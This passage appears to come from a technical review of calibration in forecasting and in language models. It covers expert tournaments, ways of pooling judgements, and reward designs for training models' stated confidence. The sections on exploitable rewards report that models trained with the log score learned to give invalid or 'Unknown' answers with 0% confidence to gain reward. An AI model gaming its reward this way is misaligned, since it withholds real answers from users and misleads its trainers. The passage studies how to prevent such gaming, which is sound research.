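Moore and colleagues note that Tetlock's experts lacked practice, training in using probabilities, rewards for accuracy, and timely, unambiguous feedback. The tournament's volunteers saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard, updated each time a question closed. But all the volunteers received this feedback, so we can't tell from the tournament how much of their good calibration was due to it.

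Moore and colleagues assigned training and teamwork at random. Volunteers who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points. An hour of training in probability reduced this to 2.0 points over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 0.7. Volunteers with two or three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one, which suggests that feedback helps most at the start or helps only in combination with other things.

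### Experts and superforecasters on AI progress

Good calibration on familiar questions does not guarantee good calibration on questions with few precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

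Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

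Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
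| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A forecaster who gives many unrelated events a 10% chance should also expect some of them to happen.

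The errors went the other way for climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general rule to expect faster technical progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the hydrogen forecasts worse. A model trained on either group's judgements from 2022 would have learned to underestimate progress in AI and to overestimate how fast the price of hydrogen would fall.

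### Turning several judgements into one target

When several experts judge the same case, the developer must decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 1%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 27% and the median is 25%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 18%. The 60% pulls the mean up, the 1% pulls the log-odds average down, and neither has much effect on the median. If the first expert had said 0%, the log-odds average would be 0% whatever the others said, so this method needs limits on how close forecasts can get to 0% or 100%.

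A developer who trains on the separate judgements makes the same choice by choosing a loss function. Squared error trains the model towards the mean of the judgements, absolute error towards their median, and squared error in log-odds towards the average of their log-odds.

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Moore and colleagues developed a method that combines forecasts in log-odds, gives less weight to old ones, and applies the correction for overcautious averages described in the previous section.

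None of these methods uses information about which expert gave which number. The statistician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. In his method, experts usually estimate quantities. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values create four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

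Suppose there are 20 test questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, we would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four ranges. Anna's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, while Ben's are 4, 6, 6 and 4, which means that his ranges are too narrow. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

score = P(χ² > 2N · Σ s_i ln(s_i / e_i))

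Here N is the number of questions, s_i is the observed share in each range, e_i is the expected share, and χ² has three degrees of freedom. Anna's score is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.006. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, because an expert could be calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful. If Anna and Ben are equally informative, Anna gets more than 99% of the weight.

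Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions only works if their skill carries over to the questions of interest. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the long-run risks to humanity. Weighting participants by their accuracy so far would therefore hardly change the pooled estimate of those risks, and it would be hard to tell whether any change was an improvement.

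### Keeping the spread of opinion

Pooling also discards information about how much the experts disagree. Suppose ten experts all give one event a 60% probability, while five give another event 30% and five give it 90%. The mean is 60% for both, so someone who had to decide today from the mean alone would treat the two events alike. But the second event is a better candidate for further investigation, because one group may know something the other does not.

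The spread also affects how much new evidence should change the estimate. This is easy to calculate with a beta distribution, which uses two positive numbers, α and β, to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean, larger numbers give a narrower distribution. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and 7 percentage points. If the same kind of event happens once, α rises by one. The first estimate rises to 4/6, or 67%, but the second only to 31/51, or 61%.

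A narrow spread in the experts' estimates can still be misleading, because it measures only how much they agree. We have to check their past record to learn how closely agreement goes with accuracy.

### What a model learns by imitating experts

Consider all cases that look the same to the model, such as patients with the same age, symptoms and history. Let t be the true frequency of the disease among them, and let q be the probability that an expert gives. Experts differ, so q varies from label to label, with mean m and variance v. If the model outputs f, its average squared loss is

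average of (f − q)² = (f − m)² + v

The second term does not depend on f, so the model does best by outputting m, the experts' average judgement for that kind of case. The same holds for the log loss when the labels are probabilities.

This means that a model can beat the experts who trained it without ever seeing an outcome. Suppose the true frequency is 20%, and experts say 30% on average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If their individual deviations are unrelated to the outcome, the expected squared distances from the true frequency are

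- individual expert: (m − t)² + v = 0.010 + 0.0225 = 0.0325
- model: (m − t)² = 0.010

The unavoidable uncertainty adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to both, so the expert's Brier score is 0.1925 and the model's is 0.17. The average estimate of nine independent experts would score 0.1725, still slightly worse than the model.

The model has shed the experts' random errors but kept the ten-point bias that they share. Collecting more labels from the same kind of expert would only fix its output more precisely at 30%. Nor would a test against further expert labels reveal the problem, because the model would agree with them on average. Had the Istanbul doctors provided the labels, a model that learned an estimate of 10% would expect 1,000 cases of breast cancer among 10,000 patients, where the published evidence implies 20. (Theory can limit how much of a teacher's miscalibration a model inherits, as a later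 section explains.)

The argument also assumes that the deviations of individual experts are noise. Suppose a doctor estimates 50% for patients who look ill and 10% for those who look well, and is right about both. If the written record doesn't mention how patients look and the two groups are equally large, the model will estimate 30% for everyone. It will be calibrated but, unlike the doctor, unable to tell the two groups apart.

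Labels that record only experts' verdicts can make a model overconfident. If every expert thinks a diagnosis is 60% likely, every expert will name it, and a model trained on the verdicts will learn to give it 100%. The model has learned how often experts choose the diagnosis rather than how likely it is to be correct. Developers who want calibrated estimates therefore have to ask experts for probabilities.

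### Mixing expert judgements with outcomes

Training on both experts and outcomes reduces the bias. With the same squared loss for each, and equal weight, the model minimises the average of (f − q)² + (f − Y)², where Y is the outcome. The best output is halfway between the experts' average and the true frequency:

f = (m + t)/2 = (30% + 20%)/2 = 25%

The remaining five-point error does not shrink with more data. Training on outcomes alone would eventually lead the model to 20%, but the observed frequency may be far from 20% when there are only a few outcomes, which is when experts are most useful.

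The best weight depends on the number of outcomes, n. The observed frequency has a variance of t(1 − t)/n. If w is the weight on the experts' average, the expected squared error of the mixture is

w² (m − t)² + (1 − w)² t(1 − t)/n

This is smallest when

w = [t(1 − t)/n] / [(m − t)² + t(1 − t)/n] = 16/(16 + n)

for the numbers in the example. The experts' average is therefore worth as much as 16 outcomes. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points:

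| Outcomes | Best weight on experts | Experts alone | Outcomes alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 10.0 | 20.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 14% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

Weighting expert judgements and outcomes equally works best with 16 outcomes, but with 100 it is worse than ignoring the experts. The weight on expert judgements should therefore fall as outcomes accumulate.

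How many outcomes an expert judgement is worth depends on its bias. With a two-point bias and a frequency of 63%, it would be worth nearly 600 outcomes. The Istanbul doctors' estimate for breast cancer would be worth only about a fifth of one outcome. The developer doesn't know the bias and has to estimate it from the experts' record on similar questions. Where no such record exists, as with long-run risks from AI, the developer can't calculate how much weight to give the experts and has to use their own judgement.

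### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

Dai and colleagues combined the two signals in their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, published in May 2026. It corrects another language model's event forecasts without changing that model. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, reads the question and the other model's stated probability. A small network attached to it then outputs a beta distribution over the probability of the event. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance is meant to show how uncertain that forecast is.

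The calibrator learns from outcomes through the probability that its distribution implies for the event:

P(Y = 1) = ∫ p · Beta(p; α, β) dp = α/(α + β)

The loss is −ln(α/(α + β)) if the event happens and −ln(β/(α + β)) if it does not. This is the log loss applied to the mean, so the expected loss is lowest when the mean equals the event's true probability. But the loss depends only on the ratio of α to β, so Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) receive the same loss whether or not the event happens. With one outcome per question, training therefore cannot determine how wide the distribution should be, which statisticians call an identifiability problem.

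Human forecasts supply the missing information. Dai and colleagues sort the human forecasts for each question into a histogram and add a second loss:

human loss = Σ_b h_b ln(h_b / B_b)

where h_b is the share of human forecasts in bin b and B_b is the probability that the calibrator's distribution gives to that bin. This loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match in every bin. It penalises a distribution that is too wide or too narrow as well as one whose centre is wrong. A single beta distribution can't represent a crowd with several separate camps, so the calibrator actually outputs a weighted mixture of five.

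A simulation with 30,000 artificial questions shows the effect. For one group of questions, the true distribution was Beta(50, 10). Training on outcomes alone gave Beta(1.4, 0.4), which has roughly the right mean but is far too wide. Adding simulated human forecasts gave Beta(44.8, 9.1). But Dai and colleagues drew these forecasts from the true distribution, so the simulated forecasters had no shared bias.

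The real data were 11,355 resolved questions, 4,229 from Metaculus and 7,126 from Polymarket. Dai and colleagues trained on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, used 1,917 from April to July 2025 to choose settings, and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. All the language models' training data ended before the test period began, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

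On Metaculus, the histogram shows the probabilities that different people submitted. Polymarket, the source of most of the questions, has only a market price, so Dai and colleagues built the histogram from prices at different times. The spread in a Polymarket histogram therefore reflects how the price moved over time. If every trader gave an event a 30% chance until some news arrived and a 90% chance afterwards, the histogram would have two peaks even though the traders never disagreed.

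The table compares calibrators trained with and without the human forecasts, for four of the seven models that supplied initial forecasts:

| Initial forecasts from | Brier: outcomes only | with human forecasts | AUROC: outcomes only | with human forecasts | ECE: outcomes only | with human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
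| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.684 | 0.686 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

Human forecasts improved the Brier score and AUROC for all seven models, but improved ECE for only four. The gains in Brier score were between 0.001 and 0.003, about as large as the variation between training runs. The consistency across models is encouraging, but all seven were tested on the same questions, so their results are not independent.

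Most of the improvement came from training on outcomes, which lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.128. Adding human forecasts lowered it by another 0.003. Because 83% of the test questions resolved "no", a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141. Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts were worse than this baseline, and the best corrected forecasts for Llama 3.3 70B were only slightly better.

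Training on human forecasts alone worked about as well as training on both, with a Brier score of 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 4. This fits the imitation argument, since the crowd was very accurate on the training questions, with a score of 0.085. But part of that accuracy probably comes from timing. The Polymarket histograms include prices from the market's opening to its close, when traders may have known most of the answer, so the human signal would already contain some information about the outcome. For the same reason, the crowd's score of 0.061 on the test questions can't be fairly compared with the scores of language models that had to answer from memory.

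Dai and colleagues varied the weight on the human loss from a tenth to ten times the weight on outcomes, and the Brier score for Claude Sonnet 4 stayed between 0.125 and 0.127. Such a small change is to be expected when the two signals largely agree, and the result is little help in choosing the best weight for a biased crowd.

Dai and colleagues also distorted the human forecasts on purpose. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

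| Human forecasts used in training | Brier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.729 | 0.030 |
| Unchanged | 0.126 | 0.744 | 0.036 |
| 10 points higher | 0.137 | 0.739 | 0.109 |
| 10 points lower | 0.125 | 0.740 | 0.030 |
| Halfway to 50% | 0.157 | 0.733 | 0.174 |
| Half replaced by random numbers | 0.144 | 0.728 | 0.138 |

Raising every human forecast by 10 points raised ECE by about 7 points, even though the calibrator also learned from outcomes with the same nominal weight. A histogram of many forecasts may constrain the mean more tightly than a single yes or no, so equal weights need not mean equal influence. AUROC barely changed, because a shared bias leaves the order of the cases mostly intact. Lowering the forecasts by 10 points did no harm, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the large share of questions that resolved "no". The random replacements hurt because they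 add bias as well as noise, pulling the mean of the original forecast towards 50% and flattening the histogram.

The calibrator worked better than simpler maps on the questions from Kalshi, which were not in its training data. For Qwen3-32B, it lowered ECE from 0.097 to 0.059, whereas Platt scaling and isotonic regression raised it. The calibrator also relies heavily on the initial forecast. Its AUROC was 0.744 with Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts but fell to 0.650 when Dai and colleagues gave it only the question, so the small model was mainly adjusting the larger model's forecasts.

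The width of the predicted distribution was a useful sign of error, since Brier scores rose fairly steadily with its variance. The models' stated confidence in their own forecasts showed no such pattern. But part of the relationship with variance is automatic, because for a given α + β, the variance of a beta distribution is greatest when its mean is 50%, where even a perfectly calibrated forecast has the highest expected Brier score. A stronger test would compare forecasts with the same mean and different variances.

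### Learning from forecasts that beat the crowd

An earlier approach used human forecasts to choose training examples. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, trained GPT-4 to imitate its own forecasts on questions where it had done better than the human crowd. Unlike training a model to imitate the crowd directly, this lets it depart from the crowd's judgement.

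Selecting forecasts by a single outcome can also teach overconfidence. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time and the crowd rightly says 70%. The model produces two forecasts for each event, 60% and 80%. When the event happens, the 80% forecast beats the crowd, and when it does not, the 60% forecast does. The selected examples therefore average

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%

With forecasts of 50% and 90%, the average would be 78%. The model learns to make more extreme forecasts than the evidence justifies, even though the crowd was perfectly calibrated and every selected forecast beat the crowd's. Keeping only forecasts close to the crowd's limits this error, but it also limits how far the model can depart from the crowd when the crowd is wrong.

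## Training on whether the model's own answers are right

When a question has a known answer, a program can check the model's reply without experts, by comparing it with the solution or running the model's code against tests. Each attempt produces an outcome within seconds, so developers can collect many of them. Developers already train reasoning models on these outcomes, but the usual reward leaves the models overconfident. A different reward can use the same outcomes to train the model's stated confidence as well.

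### How GRPO compares attempts

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or a close variant. One training step works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A checking program gives each attempt i a reward R_i.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

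   A_i = (R_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

4. If A_i, known as the advantage, is positive, the algorithm makes every token of that attempt more likely. If it is negative, the algorithm makes them less likely. A limit restricts how far one step can change a token's probability.

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and states its confidence each time. The last two columns use a reward called RLCR, explained below.

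| Attempt | Correctness reward | Advantage | RLCR reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% confident | 1 | +1.00 | 0.998 | +1.16 |
| Right, 40% confident | 1 | +1.00 | 0.640 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, 95% confident | 0 | −1.00 | −0.903 | −1.42 |
| Wrong, 40% confident | 0 | −1.00 | −0.160 | −0.41 |

The correctness reward ignores the stated confidence, so a confident error has the same advantage as a hesitant one. If all four attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With RLCR, it would still learn that the less confident errors were better. (Dividing by the standard deviation can itself distort probabilities, as the next section explains.)

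### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness:

R = z − (q − z)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average of the squared gap is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the proof for the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

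p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns an average reward of 0.36 for reporting 60% and about 0.24 for reporting 95%. Reporting the true chance, p, always earns the highest average reward, which is p². Because p² rises with p, the model can't gain by giving an answer that is less likely to be right.

RLCR rewards improvement on hard questions less than a pure correctness reward does. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected correctness reward but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds more to the expected RLCR reward (0.0925) than to the expected correctness reward (0.05).

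Strictly speaking, p is the chance that the checking program accepts the answer. If the program sometimes rejects correct answers, as in Sánchez's study, RLCR trains the model to allow for those mistakes in its confidence.

### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

The log score is also proper, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. Suppose the reward is z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. An answer with an honest 50% confidence gets 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0 + ln 1 = 0. The model therefore gets more reward for a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

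Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. Let λ be the reward for a right answer and S(q, z) the penalty for stating confidence q when the outcome is z. An honest model expects to earn

W(p) = λp − p·S(p, 1) − (1 − p)·S(p, 0)

Because honest confidence is already the best choice, a small change in q hardly affects the expected reward, and the slope of W comes only from the change in the chance of being right:

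W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

Better answers therefore never earn less as long as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. For the squared gap, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. This is never more than 1, so RLCR satisfies the condition with λ = 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is large enough. (The published proof has sign errors in its formulas for W, but the condition is correct.)

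A bounded penalty can also fail if its weight is too high. If we double RLCR's squared penalty and leave λ at 1, honest reporting earns 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. RLCR's penalty is the largest the condition allows.

### How well RLCR worked

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, separately on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA and on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed both paragraphs from a third of these questions and one from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The model made 32 attempts at each question or problem, and after each answer it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then its level of confidence.

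The results on new questions of the same kind were:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On these questions, however, it did little better than the classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. RLCR's main advantage here is that it needs only one model.

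On HotpotQA, the confidence of the model trained only on correctness was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69 and lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Most of the Brier improvement came from a better overall level of confidence, since a constant forecast equal to RLCR's accuracy would have scored 0.235. The correctness-only model's average answer-token probability also ranked answers well (AUROC 0.72), but it was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.36). Applying a recalibration map to that probability might have matched RLCR on HotpotQA without any new training.

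Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the correctness-only model wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens. RLCR also worked with other models, though less well with Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after correctness-only training.

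*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model give several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. When only one answer can be right, the confidences must not add up to more than 100%, much as in the verbalised distribution of Wang and colleagues. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be right, a set of three contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate replies from an ordinary RLCR model. But the first diagnosis in the set was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the ordinary model.

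### Which rewards a model can exploit

Damani and colleagues first tested the log score on a made-up task in which the model had to predict a random draw after seeing at most five earlier ones. The model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. When trained with the Brier score instead, it kept answering and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log-score model did not have this problem and got 59.5% right, with an ECE of 0.07. They suggest that many datasets may not trigger the problem.

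In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that it can happen with ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model, on datasets including DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. The table shows accuracy after training:

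| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score at 19% weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

With the two rewards that violate the condition, the model gave up more often on harder questions, sometimes replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%. The log score did more harm, as expected from its higher break-even point (65%, compared with 50% for the other reward). On an easier mathematics set, where the model got about 95% of the easy problems right, even the log score lowered accuracy on those problems by less than two points.

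The two studies disagree about the log score on HotpotQA. The model's size may matter, as Damani and colleagues suspected, but the choice of test questions may matter too. Damani and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with both paragraphs present, where the model gains least by giving up. Tan and colleagues also found almost no loss in accuracy when they trained and tested on the original HotpotQA, with nothing removed (64.7% against 65.7%). The log score is safe at a low enough weight if the model cannot state a confidence very close to zero. A weight of 19% is low enough if the stated confidence stays above about 0.5%, and it did no visible harm.

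Tan and colleagues also connect RLCR with the proposal of Kalai and colleagues to penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one makes answering worthwhile only above a threshold t. Now let the model state a confidence c before anyone draws the threshold, and count its answer only if c is above t. If lower thresholds are more likely, with density 2(1 − t), the average rewards are

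right: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

This is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that encourages both honesty and effort is a mixture of such tests, apart from added constants.

The choice of mixture determines which kind of error costs more. If all thresholds are equally likely, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, saying 90% then costs 0.130 in expected reward, while saying 50% costs only 0.047. Under RLCR both cost 0.04. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with rewards that punish overconfidence more tended to be less overconfident, across three models and several datasets. (The exception was a model that often failed to follow the required format.)

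A reward with sound incentives can still train a model poorly. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar across the rewards that satisfy their conditions, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33.1% with equally likely thresholds, compared with 53.1% when only correctness was rewarded. That reward's penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%, which may have made training unstable.

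### Training the number directly

Reinforcement learning treats the stated confidence as one more piece of text to reward or punish. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead apply supervised training to the probabilities from which the model picks the number. After the model has written an answer and "Confidence:", they read the probability π_i that it will write each whole number i from 0 to 100, rescaled to sum to 1. The tokenised Brier score is the squared gap averaged over all these numbers:

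loss = Σ π_i (z − i/100)²

If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 20 or 90, the loss is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.425. Training reduces it by moving probability from 90 to 20 and lower numbers. For an answer with a true probability p, the expected loss is

Σ π_i (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p, the probability that its answer is right. The method needs only a record of which answers were right, not an estimate of p, because the proper score rewards the model for reporting a number close to p, as it does in RLCR.

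Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training with the loss therefore does not guarantee good calibration, even on questions like those in training.

ConfTuner scores only the confidence and does not train the model to improve its answers. When Damani and colleagues applied a pure calibration reward to the whole reply, their model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy and ECE were both zero. Applying the reward only to the analysis and the confidence preserved accuracy, but the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

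### The numbers a model already favours

GRPO can reward a confidence value only if the model states it in one of its attempts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidences a model states before reinforcement learning. The study sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its replies, and even for wrong answers, the stated confidences clustered at a few high values.

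This slows learning. Suppose a model states the value i with probability π_i, let u_i be the expected reward for stating it, and let ū be the average expected reward over all values. The push that training gives to that value is

π_i (u_i − ū)

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and a model gives a probability of 95% in 98% of its attempts and 50% in the rest. The training push towards 50% is then 0.004. If the model gave the two estimates equally often, the push would be 0.051, about 13 times as strong. When the model gives the 50% estimate in only 2% of attempts, there is also only a 15% chance that a group of eight attempts includes it.

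When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted its confidence between a few values it used often, which corrected the average but did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the reply's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for each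 target value. The model learns the confidence from all the chosen examples but the reasoning only from those with right answers.

Starting RLCR from CalibSFT reduced its ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised its AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. Starting from CalibSFT also improved both measures for four other reinforcement learning methods. Average accuracy rose slightly.

ConfTuner only partly avoids the problem. Its loss covers every possible number, so the model can learn about a number without generating it first. But the training signal for each number is still proportional to the probability the model currently assigns it. A model that almost never outputs 30% will still be slow to learn to output it, which may partly explain Qwen2.5's modest improvement.

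### Replacing the written number

Fan, Gao and colleagues, in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026), see the written confidence number as the problem. If a model's answers have an 80% chance of being right, and it says 60% half the time and 100% half the time, its average is correct, but the variation adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score. The model can remove this penalty by always saying the same number for a given answer. But in practice, models use the same few numbers for right and wrong answers.

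Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, that have no other use. At the end of the reply, it reads the model's scores for the two tokens and computes

c = σ(score of H − score of L)

This resembles P(True), except that the two tokens get their meaning from training. Because c is a smooth function of the model's parameters, the developer can calculate exactly how to change them to reduce the squared gap between c and its target. GRPO still trains the answer, but CREDO gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differs most from c, such as confident errors and unexpected successes.

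On mathematics, the readout gave users 372 confidence thresholds to choose from, compared with 15 for RLCR. Among the more confident half of the answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. On programming problems, the figures were 88.5% and 80.9%.

Reading a continuous confidence from a model trained to write its confidence as a number brings only part of this gain. When Fan and colleagues averaged the digits that the RLCR model might write, weighted by their probabilities, its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.831 to 0.852, but its ECE stayed at about 0.16. Calibration improved only when the model was trained on the readout.

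CREDO's target is also halfway between the attempt's correctness and the group's success rate, which makes it less noisy but biased. Suppose the model succeeds in 40% of attempts at a question, but one attempt shows clear signs of being right and has a 90% chance of being correct. With eight attempts per question, this target trains the confidence for that attempt towards 68% instead of 90%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the bias and report that using the attempt's own correctness alone gave a lower ECE on code, but worse accuracy and Brier scores. Learning is also slow when the confidence c is close to 0% or 100%, because the gradient contains the factor c(1 − c). Users can see the confidence only if the developer's service reports it, whereas a written number appears in the reply.

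The studies differ on what most needs fixing. Damani and colleagues change the reward, CalibSFT changes the model's behaviour before training with the reward begins, and Fan and colleagues argue that no redesign of the reward can remove the drawbacks of sampling a number. These explanations are compatible. CalibSFT and CREDO both improved on plain RLCR, but they were tested on different questions, and no experiment compares them directly.

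The studies also disagree about how RLCR affects accuracy. Compared with training on correctness alone, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on mathematics in the original study and by 2.4 points in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but raised it by 1.2 points in the study of confidence priors. The theory rules out an incentive to give worse answers, but it doesn't predict how much a model will learn in a fixed amount of training.

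### Whether calibration carries over to other questions

The table shows how RLCR and correctness-only training compare on kinds of questions that were not used in training. The other sets in the first four rows include trivia, science and reading comprehension.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
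| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | five other sets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | mathematics | eight other sets | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
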